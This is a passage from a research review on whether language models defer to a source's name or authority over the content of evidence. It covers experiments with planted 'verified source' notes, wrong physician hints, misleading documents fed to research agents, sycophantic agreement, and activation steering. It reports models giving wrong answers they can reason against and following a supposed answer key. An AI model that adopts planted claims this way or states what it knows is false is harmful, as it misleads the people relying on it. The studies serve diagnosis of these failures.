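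### Relevance before authority

In an early test, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) varied the content that models read but left out its sources. They collected disputed yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for web pages on both sides. They showed a model two paragraphs at a time, one supporting yes and one supporting no, and told it to answer from the text alone. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. The study covered five models of the time, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat.

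The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs to see which changes raised their win rates. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph. Compared with this control, adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or extra information made no difference or lowered it.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and ignore features that people find important. Relying too heavily on relevance is clearly a fault, since a page doesn't become better evidence by repeating the question. But the models may have been right to ignore the added references, because a language model wrote them and a reference that nobody has checked is a surface cue.

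The models never saw a web address, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have favored a famous source over a better argument. Later researchers restored the source names and found that models clearly preferred some sources over others with the same content. The newest experiments test whether these preferences persist when one source has better evidence.

### Track record, quality and independence

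Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 fictional scenarios about everyday facts, such as which cabinet holds a reference binder. A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10:00. Observers later report its location, and the model must choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00.

In eight versions of each scenario, two messages report that the binder has moved. The versions combine three factors:

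- Track record: both observers were right in 7 of their last 8 reports, or both were right in 4 of 8.
- Evidence quality: a photograph or other record gives the binder's full identifier, or only part of it.
- Independence: the messages come from two separate observations, or both pass on the same one.

In two more versions, the observers contradict each other and have unequal track records, which the researchers swap. The table gives results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The first column shows the share of cases in which the model correctly named the better record when asked. The other columns show how many percentage points each change moved the model's choices.

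| Model | Names the better record | Records swapped | Better evidence quality | Separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

GPT-6 Sol's answers always agreed with the observer who had the better record. This deference was justified, because a track record is evidence. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the observer with the better record but gave that record no weight in its answers, which is a mistake of too little deference.

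Qwen's answers might be defensible, because each scenario includes the trusted record from 10:00, and a model that assumes binders rarely move has some reason to stay with the earlier location, whoever reports a change. But its answers also hardly changed when two agreeing observers had good track records instead of poor ones. Qwen must therefore usually have either accepted reports from observers who were right half the time or rejected reports from observers who were nearly always right, and both are hard to defend.

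Naming the better record is also an easy test, since both models could pick a winner without fully understanding the records. When both observers had a 7-in-8 record, GPT-5.4 identified the tie only 4.3% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.3%.

The results for independence are harder to judge. Suppose there are only two cabinets and both observers are right 7 times in 8. Two separate observations favour the new location by 49 to 1, and a single observation that both observers pass on favours it by 7 to 1. Either is enough to change the answer unless the reader thought a move very unlikely. If the observers are right only half the time, their reports are not evidence either way, whether or not they observed separately. A careful reader's answer should therefore depend mostly on the track records and rarely on whether the observations were separate.

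GPT-6 Sol came close to this. Better records for both observers made it 94.3 points more likely to accept their report, while separate observations added 0.7 points. For GPT-5.4, better records added 10.9 points and separate observations added 70.2. The second observation raised GPT-5.4's acceptance almost as much when both observers were no better than chance, so the model seems to have counted observations without accounting for how accurate the observers were.

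Another test measured whether models can distinguish a new observation from a repeated one. Claude Opus 4.7's acceptance of a report rose 17.3 points when the same messenger repeated it, and another 9.7 when a different messenger passed on the same observation. A separate observation added 27.0 points, the same as the two kinds of repetition combined. For GPT-5.4, the two kinds of repetition together added only 4.0 points, while a separate observation added 75.0. GPT-5.4 did much better than the small open-weight models that Schuster and colleagues tested, where repeating a social media claim could make the models favor it over a government agency's.

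Evidence quality moved choices by at most 15.1 points in any model, and by at most 12 in the models in the table. "Quality" here means only whether an identifier is complete, so these small effects don't show that models respond to sources and not to evidence. If a photograph shows the first half of the binder's tag, a reader may still be fairly sure that it is the right binder, and a small effect would then be reasonable.

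The two observers also always had evidence of the same quality. No scenario compared a reliable observer who had a blurred photograph with an unreliable one who had a clear photograph, so the study doesn't show which observer the models would favor. The effects aren't fixed, since Zhang and colleagues changed some of them considerably by adding a written rule for weighing evidence.

### An outlet's name against an article's sourcing

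Liao and Cao paired reputable news outlets with poorly sourced articles. They showed image-reading models pictures of news pages from four outlets with high credibility ratings, including Reuters and the BBC, and four with low ratings, including the *National Enquirer*. Each article had a well-sourced and a poorly sourced version, and the models answered yes or no when asked whether the page was a credible news source.

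The main results come from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table converts its average log-odds into the probability of answering yes.

| Outlet | Well sourced | Poorly sourced |
|---|---|---|
| High credibility | 99% | 83% |
| Low credibility | 27% | 1% |

A poorly sourced article under a respected outlet's name did far better than a well-sourced one under a disreputable outlet's name. The outlet's name had 1.79 times the effect of the sourcing on the log-odds scale. This ratio was above 1 in five of the seven models tested and ranged from 0.44 to 3.44. Measured in percentage points, the 1.79 would be about 3.7, which is one reason not to read much into the exact number.

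The web address alone also outweighed the sourcing in four of the seven models. A named author or an authority quoted in the article never did. Page layout did in only one model, the small InternVL3-2B. Liao and Cao infer that models defer specifically to outlets rather than to anything that looks authoritative.

The question the model was asked could explain much of this, since one bad article should change a reader's opinion of Reuters only a little. An author's byline is even weaker evidence about the outlet, which could be why it had so little effect. Given this, it is surprising that one well-sourced article multiplied the odds of a yes by about 26, even though the model already knew the outlet.

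The model's opinions of the outlets were also mostly sensible. They agreed closely with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sites (rank correlation 0.88). That figure is imprecise because it covers only eight outlets, and the model clearly overrated the *Daily Mail*. But a prior opinion that is roughly right should be given some weight.

When the same model was asked whether an article cited specific sources, it answered almost entirely from the text, and the outlet's name had almost no effect. Liao and Cao take this to mean that the model can read the evidence but defers to the name anyway. It could equally mean that the model answered two different questions appropriately.

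### Arguments the model can read in full

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and language models rate the logical accuracy of comments that carried different source labels. Some of the comments contained a logical fallacy. People gave sound comments similar ratings whatever the label, but the label influenced how harshly they judged fallacious ones. The labels had little effect on the language models' ratings. The models differed from one another in how strict they were and how well they noticed bad reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash separated sound from fallacious comments most clearly.

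This is what a careful reader would do with an argument they can check in full. The result is good evidence against the idea that models always defer to a label. It is weaker evidence about factual claims, where the reader usually can't check everything.

For factual claims, a more authoritative source can even move a model away from the claim. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varied a source's authority and the level of evidence it offered, then measured how far four models changed their stance. For clearly false claims, all four moved further towards the claim as the source became more authoritative. The shift was one to two points on the study's scale when the source was the World Health Organization. All four moved further away from absolutist claims, which allow no exceptions, as authority increased, and Llama-3.3-70B's stance fell by three points.

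This may be because the models treated the attribution as suspect, since health agencies rarely speak in absolutes. These results average over the levels of evidence, so they show that authority has an effect but not whether that effect is larger than the effect of evidence.

Research agents, which search for documents and write up what they find, are influenced by a source's presentation as well as its name. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of agent software and language model on misleading documents. On average, they adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the source had high authority and 46.2% when it had low authority.

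The document's format made more difference:

| Format of the misleading document | False conclusion adopted |
|---|---|
| Research paper | 61.0% |
| Blog | 53.0% |
| News article | 44.0% |
| Social media post | 37.5% |

The research paper did best and the post worst in all six combinations. A paper's format is partly a surface cue, but real papers tend to report more checks than posts, so some extra trust is reasonable. The low-authority figure is perhaps more worrying, because agents that adopt false conclusions from weak sources almost half the time have a problem much broader than deference to prestige.

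How much a source says also affects its influence. Pradhan and Goley gave six reasoning models reports from four sources that didn't all agree and calculated each source's share of the total influence. When one source made only a bare claim, its share was at most 25%, an equal share, in every subject area and every model. An unsupported assertion got no special weight in this test, unlike the "verified" notes that overturned many correct answers to trivia questions.

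### Search agents and better items

Song and colleagues tested whether models favor a source's name over better content when searching the live web. Twelve models searched for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests. The researchers first compared items that met the same requirements, and called a source preferred if the model chose its items significantly more often than average. They then calculated the inversion rate, how often a model chose the worse item when two items differed by one requirement.

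| Worse item comes from | Better item comes from | Worse item chosen (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred source | Dispreferred source | 68% |
| Neutral source | Neutral source | 19% |
| Dispreferred source | Preferred source | 2% |

Source names alone may not explain the gap between 68% and 2%. A source counts as preferred if the model tends to choose its items, and the model might choose them because they have fuller descriptions or some other advantage that the list of requirements leaves out. Any such advantage would also affect the results in this table.

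The researchers measured the effect of site names and web addresses by hiding them and then restoring them. They scored each source by how many percentage points more often the model would choose its items than those of an average source. Restoring the names and addresses raised preferred sources' scores by an average of 5.8 points and lowered dispreferred sources' scores by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models in this comparison, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

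For the four most common sources in each type of search, scores that differed reliably from zero had medians of +15 and −18. The comparison is rough because the two sets of sources aren't the same, but it suggests much of the preference remains when the names are hidden. Some of this remaining preference could reflect authority if a model recognises a site by its style.

In the relabelling test, Song and colleagues swapped the labels on equally suitable items, which better isolates the effect of the name. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models chose an item when it carried the preferred label.

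| Type of search | Smallest effect | Median model | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 19.2 | 40.0 | 64.7 |
| Hotels | 2.5 | 11.5 | 24.1 |
| Academic papers | 8.8 | 13.8 | 21.4 |

An effect of 40 points means models chose the item with the preferred label 70% of the time, and an effect of 13.8 points means they did so about 57% of the time. So names strongly influenced choices of products and had less influence on choices of hotels and papers. The researchers didn't swap the labels on the unequal pairs, a test that would show how often a name alone makes a model pass over a better item.

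Some of the effect comes from missing information in the listings. When a shopper set a price limit and a listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preferred shop's share of choices in all five models tested. The share fell by 28.3 points from 87.6% for Tulu-3-8B, but by only 2.8 points from 96.4% for Qwen3.5-27B. Guessing a missing price from a shop's reputation is reasonable if the reputation is accurate, but it can't explain a preference that persists once both prices are known.

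These searches are only indirectly about evidence. A listing that meets more requirements suits the user better, but it isn't better evidence that a claim is true. Even in the searches for papers, the requirements describe what the user wants to find, not how sound the research is. A shopper may also have good reasons to care about the shop, such as delivery or returns.

The sources that models prefer don't always have more authority, either. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. These are all large, well-known companies, so prominence can't explain the differences. The results show that a source's name can affect a model's choice even when the model has relevant content in front of it. They are weaker evidence of how models treat a poor study in a prestigious journal.

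### Can models tell strong studies from weak ones?

A model that can't judge a study's quality has little to weigh against a journal's reputation. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with medical research in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and weighs them by quality. They took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit whose reviews are influential in medicine, and gave 24 models the studies behind each answer. The models had to say whether a treatment's effect was higher, lower, no different or uncertain, or whether the data were insufficient.

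DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. Models did better when Cochrane had rated the evidence as more certain, and worst when the correct answer was that the effect was uncertain, where they tended to give a definite answer instead. Telling them to consider each study's design and population, and to grade its evidence, didn't remove the pattern.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism. The models' reluctance to answer "uncertain" supports this, but another of the paper's arguments is weaker. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% when none did. But a study counted as agreeing only if DeepSeek V3 gave the review's answer after reading that study alone. So when no study agreed, the model had answered wrongly from each study separately, yet it still got 41% of the questions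 right when it read the studies together. That looks more like some ability to combine evidence than a failure to question it.

Stating the strength of evidence outright seems to be harder. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade medical claims on a four-level scale, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical tool trained on the models' internal representations did better, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

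Tayebi Arasteh found that the internal signal came largely from the wording of the claims and didn't carry over to other topics or grading systems, so it doesn't show that the models have hidden knowledge of how good the evidence is. The models also saw only a short claim, without the study behind it. A doctor who read only that a drug lowers blood pressure couldn't tell whether the finding came from one small trial or twenty large ones. The chance-level grades are a good reason not to rely on a model's rating of a bare claim, but they are weak evidence of how it would judge a full report.

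*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) did supply the results, and tested newer models. It asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 real experimental results, some closely related to the hypothesis and others barely related.

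Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude would assign the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT about 74%. On average, their probabilities also rose after supporting results and fell after contrary ones. But the probabilities were too low overall, and neither model did significantly better than always answering 50%. Both models also shifted their probabilities more than the results justified.

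The models had particular trouble judging relevance in the drug experiments. Biologists consider a result for a different drug quite informative if that drug works by the same mechanism. The models gave such results too little weight and gave too much to broad summaries of activity across all genes. These were errors in judging evidence and were not caused by a famous name.

Models can also misjudge how many separate studies they are reading. A single medical trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report and later analyses of the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave such papers too much credit as separate evidence, even when they recognised that the papers came from the same trial. The study covers only 14 hand-picked groups of publications, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Its result matches Zhang and colleagues'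 finding that a model can identify a relevant fact about a source and then fail to use it.

### What holds across the designs

Better content nearly always helped, whoever supplied it. The image-reading models rated both respected and disreputable outlets as more credible when their content was well sourced. Search agents chose the better item about four times in five when neither source was preferred. Authority and content usually both affected the judgement, and authority outweighed content when the sources differed greatly in authority but little in content.

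On the Bayesian account, evidence should count for more when it comes from a reliable source. The Welsh students tested by Hahn and colleagues judged arguments this way, but the models didn't clearly do so. In Liao and Cao's tests, good sourcing added about as much to the log-odds for disreputable outlets (3.2) as for respected ones (3.3). Zhang and colleagues found no reliable interaction between track record and evidence quality in any model for which they could estimate one, although the effects of quality were so small that an interaction would have been hard to detect.

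The wording of the task mattered in every comparison that allows a check. Names had little or no influence when models judged whether an article cited its sources or whether an argument was logical, but much more when models judged an outlet or chose between listings with missing details. A large effect of authority in one task therefore doesn't predict a large effect in another. Much of the influence on judgments of outlets and incomplete listings may be reasonable.

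These experiments don't test the hardest case, which would involve swapping the journals of a large randomised trial and a small uncontrolled study of the same treatment, then asking the model whether the treatment works. The studies that use real differences in scientific quality don't vary the source, and those that vary the source use artificial or minor differences in quality.

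## Is deferring to a source the same thing as agreeing with the user?

Most models respond differently to the same false claim depending on whether a source or the user makes it, but researchers disagree about what this means. Some think a model has one general tendency to accept what it reads, which grows stronger when the speaker seems more reliable. Others think deferring to a source and agreeing with the user are separate behaviours.

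*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to a source and agreeing with the user come from one tendency. It says a model rightly revises its answers in light of its input, but becomes sycophantic when it gives the user's opinion too much weight. Kumar and Chopra argue that the two are separate behaviours. Their behavioural results fit either view, so most of the argument depends on what researchers have found inside the models.

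### The same wrong answer from a source and from a user

Kumar and Chopra gave eight models 1,024 questions in which either "the verified source" or a user who claimed to be a domain expert endorsed a wrong answer. The table shows how much each endorsement changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
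| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models distinguished less between the user and the source. The user had 85% as much effect as the source on Qwen3.5-27B, 75% as much on OLMo-3.1-32B, and about as much on OLMo-2-32B.

Some of the gap comes from the wording, because the source stated the answer flatly while the user was only "pretty sure" of it. In a later experiment, Kumar and Chopra compared a similar pair of sentences with a pair that differed only in the label, "verified expert source" or "user". With identical wording, the gap fell from 86.5 to 38.9 points in GPT-OSS, from 58.8 to 26.5 in OLMo-3.1 and from 34.8 to 15.6 in Qwen3.5, even though the user no longer claimed any expertise. Moving the endorsement from after the answer options to before the question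 made little difference.

A careful reader with only one way of weighing claims would also give more weight to a verified expert than to an unknown user, so the remaining gap doesn't show that there are two mechanisms.

### When models side with the user

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, seem to report the opposite. For each of a set of reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia, they wrote one passage with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. They presented one passage as text retrieved from a database and the other as part of the user's message. The table gives average error rates for six models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

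| Passage shown first | Errors when the user's passage was wrong | Errors when the database's passage was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Database's | 21.5% | 7.2% |
| User's | 17.9% | 9.9% |

The models made more errors when the user was wrong, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models trusting the user's authority as a human too much. But a model that always sided with the user would have scored 100% when the user was right and 0% when the user was wrong. These models usually gave the right answer regardless of who supplied it, perhaps because they already knew it or because the altered passage read oddly.

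Passage order seems to matter a good deal in Li and colleagues' results, although they also conclude that it isn't a significant factor. Putting the user's passage first cut the average gap from 14.3 to 8.1 points. In one model, Vicuna, the gap fell from 23.1 to 1.5.

The prompt's wording may also explain the preference. The user wrote "Please read the following paragraphs and answer my questions" before the passage, so a model that relied on the passage may simply have been doing what the user asked. Li and colleagues distinguish their result from sycophancy because the user expresses no preference and only wants an accurate answer. That seems right, but it also means the experiment is weak evidence about whether models agree with a user's opinions.

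The two results don't really conflict. Kumar and Chopra described the source as verified and had the user offer a bare opinion. Li and colleagues gave the database no such label, had the user supply a whole passage, and tested different, mostly older models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compares the user and an external source more directly by having them back different wrong answers, so a model's knowledge of the right answer doesn't favor either one. Models followed the external source more often, in many cases by a large margin.

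### How researchers find a direction and remove it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each small piece of text. An activation direction is a pattern in those numbers that researchers associate with some feature of the input. Kumar and Chopra found a "source direction" in three steps:

1. They ran the model on many questions without a note, recorded the activation at a chosen layer and place in the text, and took the average.
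2. They did the same with a note in which the verified source endorsed a wrong answer.
3. They subtracted the first average from the second and scaled the difference to a length of 1.

They found a "user direction" in the same way, with the user's claim in place of the note. To remove a direction *v* from an activation *h*, they used this formula:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how much of the activation lies along the direction, and α sets how much of that to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

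Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and the average activation is (1, 2) without a note and (4, 6) with one. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). If the activation *h* for some question is (5, 10), then *h* · *v* = 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) from *h* leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along *v*.

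Removal doesn't quite return the model to the state it would have been in without the note. In the example, the average activation without a note has a component of 2.2 along the direction, and removal sets that component to zero. An answer could therefore change because the removal disrupted the model in some other way. Kumar and Chopra checked for this by removing random directions, which changed error rates by no more than about 2 points.

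### What removal does to each kind of deference

If deferring to a source and agreeing with the user were the same tendency, removing either direction should weaken both. The table shows the change in how often each model gave the endorsed wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
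| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| OLMo-2 | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |

Deferring to a source and agreeing with the user are most clearly separate in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. Qwen3.5 initially gave the source's wrong answer about 87% of the time and the user's about 59%. Removing the source direction eliminated roughly 80% of its compliance with the source but only 28% of its compliance with the user. Removing the user direction eliminated about 12% of its compliance with the source and 70% of its compliance with the user. The difference in starting rates can't explain why each removal mainly affected its own kind of compliance.

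The evidence for separation is weaker in OLMo-3.1. Removing its source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra still count the model as evidence for separation because removing each direction had a larger effect on the kind of endorsement used to fit that direction than on the other kind. But the result suggests that whatever the source direction measures in OLMo-3.1 contributes to both deference to sources and agreement with the user.

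In OLMo-2, removing the user direction did not change agreement with the user. Removing a third direction, which captures the difference between the model's usual assistant manner and its role-playing, reduced source compliance by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction did. Kumar and Chopra therefore leave OLMo-2 out of their causal claim.

Gemma-4 is a different kind of exception. It often follows the verified-source note, and a direction fitted to endorsements tracks how strong the endorsement sounds. But removing that direction lowered its rate of wrong answers only from 58.7% to 55.8%, so the direction evidently reflects something about the note without controlling the model's answer. The method therefore can't show whether deferring to a source and agreeing with the user are one tendency or two in Gemma-4.

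### Two directions that are almost the same

The source and user directions are very similar. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were at right angles, ranged from 0.90 to 0.995. It was highest in GPT-OSS, where the directions are about 6 degrees apart.

At that angle, removing the user direction leaves about a tenth of the average change that the source note produces. GPT-OSS still gave the source's wrong answer almost as often as before, so that remainder must have been enough to make it defer. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large part the two directions share represents the fact that somebody endorsed an answer, while the small part that differs produces the effect of who endorsed it. They present this as an interpretation because they haven't tested the two parts separately.

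Another experiment seems to support a partial overlap between deferring to a source and agreeing with the user. Kumar and Chopra fitted an "authority direction" to trivia questions with endorsements from a source, then added it to each model's activations during conversations in which a user kept insisting on something false. GPT-OSS gave in to the user in 91% of conversations, up from 39%, and Qwen3.5 in 63%, up from 45%. The changes in the other three models were too small to distinguish from noise.

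But the large GPT-OSS result is hard to interpret. In one example from Kumar and Chopra, the altered model fell into repetitive loops and never corrected the user, which the grader counted as giving in. A weaker dose at the same layer lowered the rate to 24.5%. Some of the increase may therefore come from damaging the model rather than making it more agreeable.

### Changing who seems to be speaking

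Another weakness of the removal results is that the two directions might partly capture position or phrasing, since the source's note came before the question and the user's claim came after it, in different words. Kumar and Chopra therefore built a separate test, which they call an attribution patch.

The researchers measured how the average activation changed when a source endorsed an answer (*s*) and when a user did (*u*). They subtracted *u* from *s* and removed the component of the result along the average of *s* and *u*. The remainder represents the contrast between source and user without what the two endorsements share. They then added this remainder to the activations for the endorsement, or subtracted it, without changing the text.

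Shifting the signal from source to user made models less compliant with the source, closing 55% of the gap in Qwen3.5, 61% in GPT-OSS and 57% in OLMo-3.1. Shifting it from user to source made them more compliant with the user. The patch worked with three wordings and in both positions, which largely rules out the objection about phrasing and placement.

The patching result doesn't rule out a single tendency behind both behaviors. The patch contrasts a "verified expert source" with "the user", who differ in reliability as well as in role. If a model weighed every claim by how reliable the speaker seemed, changing its internal signal of reliability would change its answers in the same way. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the patch may change more than the speaker's identity. A better test would include a verified user and an unverified source, to show whether the patch separates speakers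 by role or by reliability.

### Evidence for a shared tendency

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that models that defer more to the user also update more from other sources, and that interventions that raise or lower one do the same to the other. The two also depend on overlapping sets of weights. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes conformity to a group as a scaled-up form of sycophancy toward one user, and proposes that a single hidden factor may govern both.

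Overlapping weights and separate directions are compatible, because a model could recognise a source and a user by different signals, then use much the same process to decide how far to defer. Removing one signal would mostly affect one behaviour, as in Qwen3.5, while changing the shared process would affect both. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, although no experiment has traced all of these steps in one model.

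Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, offer more evidence of shared signals. Their prompts say, for example, that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple, then ask what colour grass is. They fitted an authority direction using only prompts in which the claim was true, so the direction couldn't simply represent the claim being false.

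One study compared five ways of making a claim seem more or less authoritative: its wording, the credibility of its source, cited evidence, consensus and first-person confidence. In both Qwen and Llama models, a direction fitted to any one of the first four also worked on the other three. For instance, a direction fitted to cited evidence also made a model more likely to accept a claim whose authority came from its source. These models may therefore represent a credible source and a citation in much the same way.

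By contrast, changing the first-person statement "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered the Qwen model's choices by only about one percentage point. Similarly, GPT-5.4 and Grok barely responded to a user's claim to be an expert. Discounting such claims is sensible, because anyone can make them. Shih and colleagues didn't compare users with sources, so their result groups several kinds of authority together but doesn't show whether agreement with the user belongs in that group.

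They also tested whether a model uses this direction without steering. They took matching high-authority and low-authority prompts and exchanged only the amount of activation along the direction, at eight layers. They report that this closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, but their measure adds the effects of both exchanges, so a complete reversal would score 200%. On average, each exchange closed 34% of the gap in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. Random directions had almost no effect, so the authority direction does contribute, but most of the effect of authority must come from something else.

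The direction was also specific to its task. Shih and colleagues fitted directions to questions about colours and then used them on questions about what objects are made of, where they had about 15% of the effect of directions fitted to the new task. In questions about countries and states, the direction could identify high-authority prompts almost perfectly, but altering it at any single layer hardly changed the answers. As with Gemma-4, a model can contain a representation of authority that researchers can read but that doesn't control its answer.

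Even agreement with the user may be several different behaviors. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, flattery and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that flattery and group pressure engage different internal pathways. But the sycophancy direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) captured agreement in general, and steering with it could make a model less likely to agree with true statements. The name researchers give a direction depends on the prompts they used to fit it, and may be more specific than what the direction captures.

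### Where in the model the answer changes

Three studies looked for the layer at which an outside influence changes a model's output. Joswin and colleagues studied wrong hints attributed to a physician. They applied the model's final step, which turns an activation into an answer, to the activations at every earlier layer to find the point after which the hinted answer stayed ahead. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used a similar layer-by-layer measure for a user's wrong opinion. Liao and Cao ran a model on the same news page with two different mastheads, then copied activations from one run into the other, layer by layer, to see where this changed the model's judgement of credibility.

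| Study | Influence | Model | Layer | Share of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joswin and colleagues | Physician's hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 53% |
| Joswin and colleagues | Physician's hint | Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 67% |
| Joswin and colleagues | Physician's hint | Qwen3-8B | 29 | 81% |
| *When Truth Is Overridden* | User's opinion | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 59% |
| Liao and Cao | Outlet's name | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19–21 | 68–75% |

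In Llama-3.1-8B, the physician's influence and the user's took effect at nearly the same depth. Liao and Cao also found the outlet's effect about 68% of the way through a second model, InternVL3-8B. These similarities are only weak evidence of a common mechanism, because any influence on a one-word answer has to show up by the time the model settles on that answer. The process can start much earlier, as Kumar and Chopra's removal worked at layer 5 of 64 in Qwen3.5.

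Liao and Cao go further and infer that the outlet and the content use one shared pathway, in which the outlet's name produces a larger signal. Copying the activation for a different outlet transferred 76% of the outlet's effect at these layers, and copying the activation for better or worse sourcing transferred 75% of the sourcing's effect. But they copied the whole activation at the last piece of text, where the model has to combine everything that bears on its answer. It would combine the outlet and the content there even if it had processed them separately until then.

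### Does authority erase the right answer?

The strongest claim about the late layers comes from Joswin and colleagues, who say that a physician's wrong hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer, rather than just stopping the model from giving it.

Their evidence comes from probes, small statistical tools that read information from a model's activations. They trained probes to identify the correct option from activations recorded without a hint, then applied them to activations recorded with one. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the critical layer, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The probes continued to work on questions where the model had resisted the hint.

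A simpler explanation for this result is that the probe could have learned to predict the model's upcoming answer instead of the correct one. Without a hint, the model had answered all of these questions correctly, so the two were always the same letter. Once a hint changes the model's answer, such a probe will output the hinted letter and score close to zero, whether or not the correct answer is still represented elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that the model's upcoming answer changed at a particular depth, but not that the knowledge was gone. A better test would be to train a new probe on activations recorded with hints. If that probe could still identify the correct option, the information must have survived.

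Joswin and colleagues also looked for a general authority signal. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. Adding this difference to the same question without a hint reproduced 63–82% of the changed answers, but adding the average difference across all questions reproduced at most 7%. They conclude that no general "trust more" direction exists. However, the difference for a single question also reflects which letter the physician suggested, and averaging over many questions largely cancels this out. The test prompts also contained no hint, so a general increase in trust would have had nothing to affect.

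They ran a fairer version of the test, using prompts that contained a hint from a student or resident. Adding the average difference between the physician and the first-year student still had almost no effect. This rules out a simple direction at that layer, but Shih and colleagues found a partly effective direction by intervening at several layers.

Written reasoning gives more direct evidence of whether a model still has the relevant knowledge. In the diabetes example, Gemma-2-9B worked out the right values and then chose an option that contradicted them, which it couldn't have done if the hint had removed that knowledge. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes similar cases in larger reasoning models, which often reason to the correct answer, sometimes over hundreds of words, and then explicitly follow a hint instead. One model, Step-3.5-Flash, identified option B as medically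 correct but answered D because a supposed answer key listed D.

Reasoning doesn't always help. Joswin and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B about a newborn whose nappies smelled of caramel. Without a hint, it recognised the smell as a sign of maple syrup urine disease. When the prompt included a physician's suggestion of the treatment for a different disorder, phenylketonuria, the model supported the physician's answer by falsely explaining that the smell pointed to phenylketonuria.

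## Why do models come to rely on who said it?

Models probably learn from their training text to rely on who said something, and later training can strengthen, weaken or reverse this tendency. Researchers have deliberately produced source preferences through both kinds of training, but only in small experiments, mostly with invented sources. They can still only infer what caused the preferences of any particular commercial chatbot.

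### Sources that are usually right

A model could pick up a source's reputation from what people write about it. For example, many web pages call the *National Enquirer* a tabloid, and few people cite it in an argument. Schuster and colleagues claim that training text reflects human judgements of credibility and that models learn these judgements from the text, but they don't test this.

A model could also learn from sources' track records. If reports credited to a museum's press office usually agree with other text about the museum, and reports credited to a gossip site often don't, a model that has learned this difference will predict new text more accurately.

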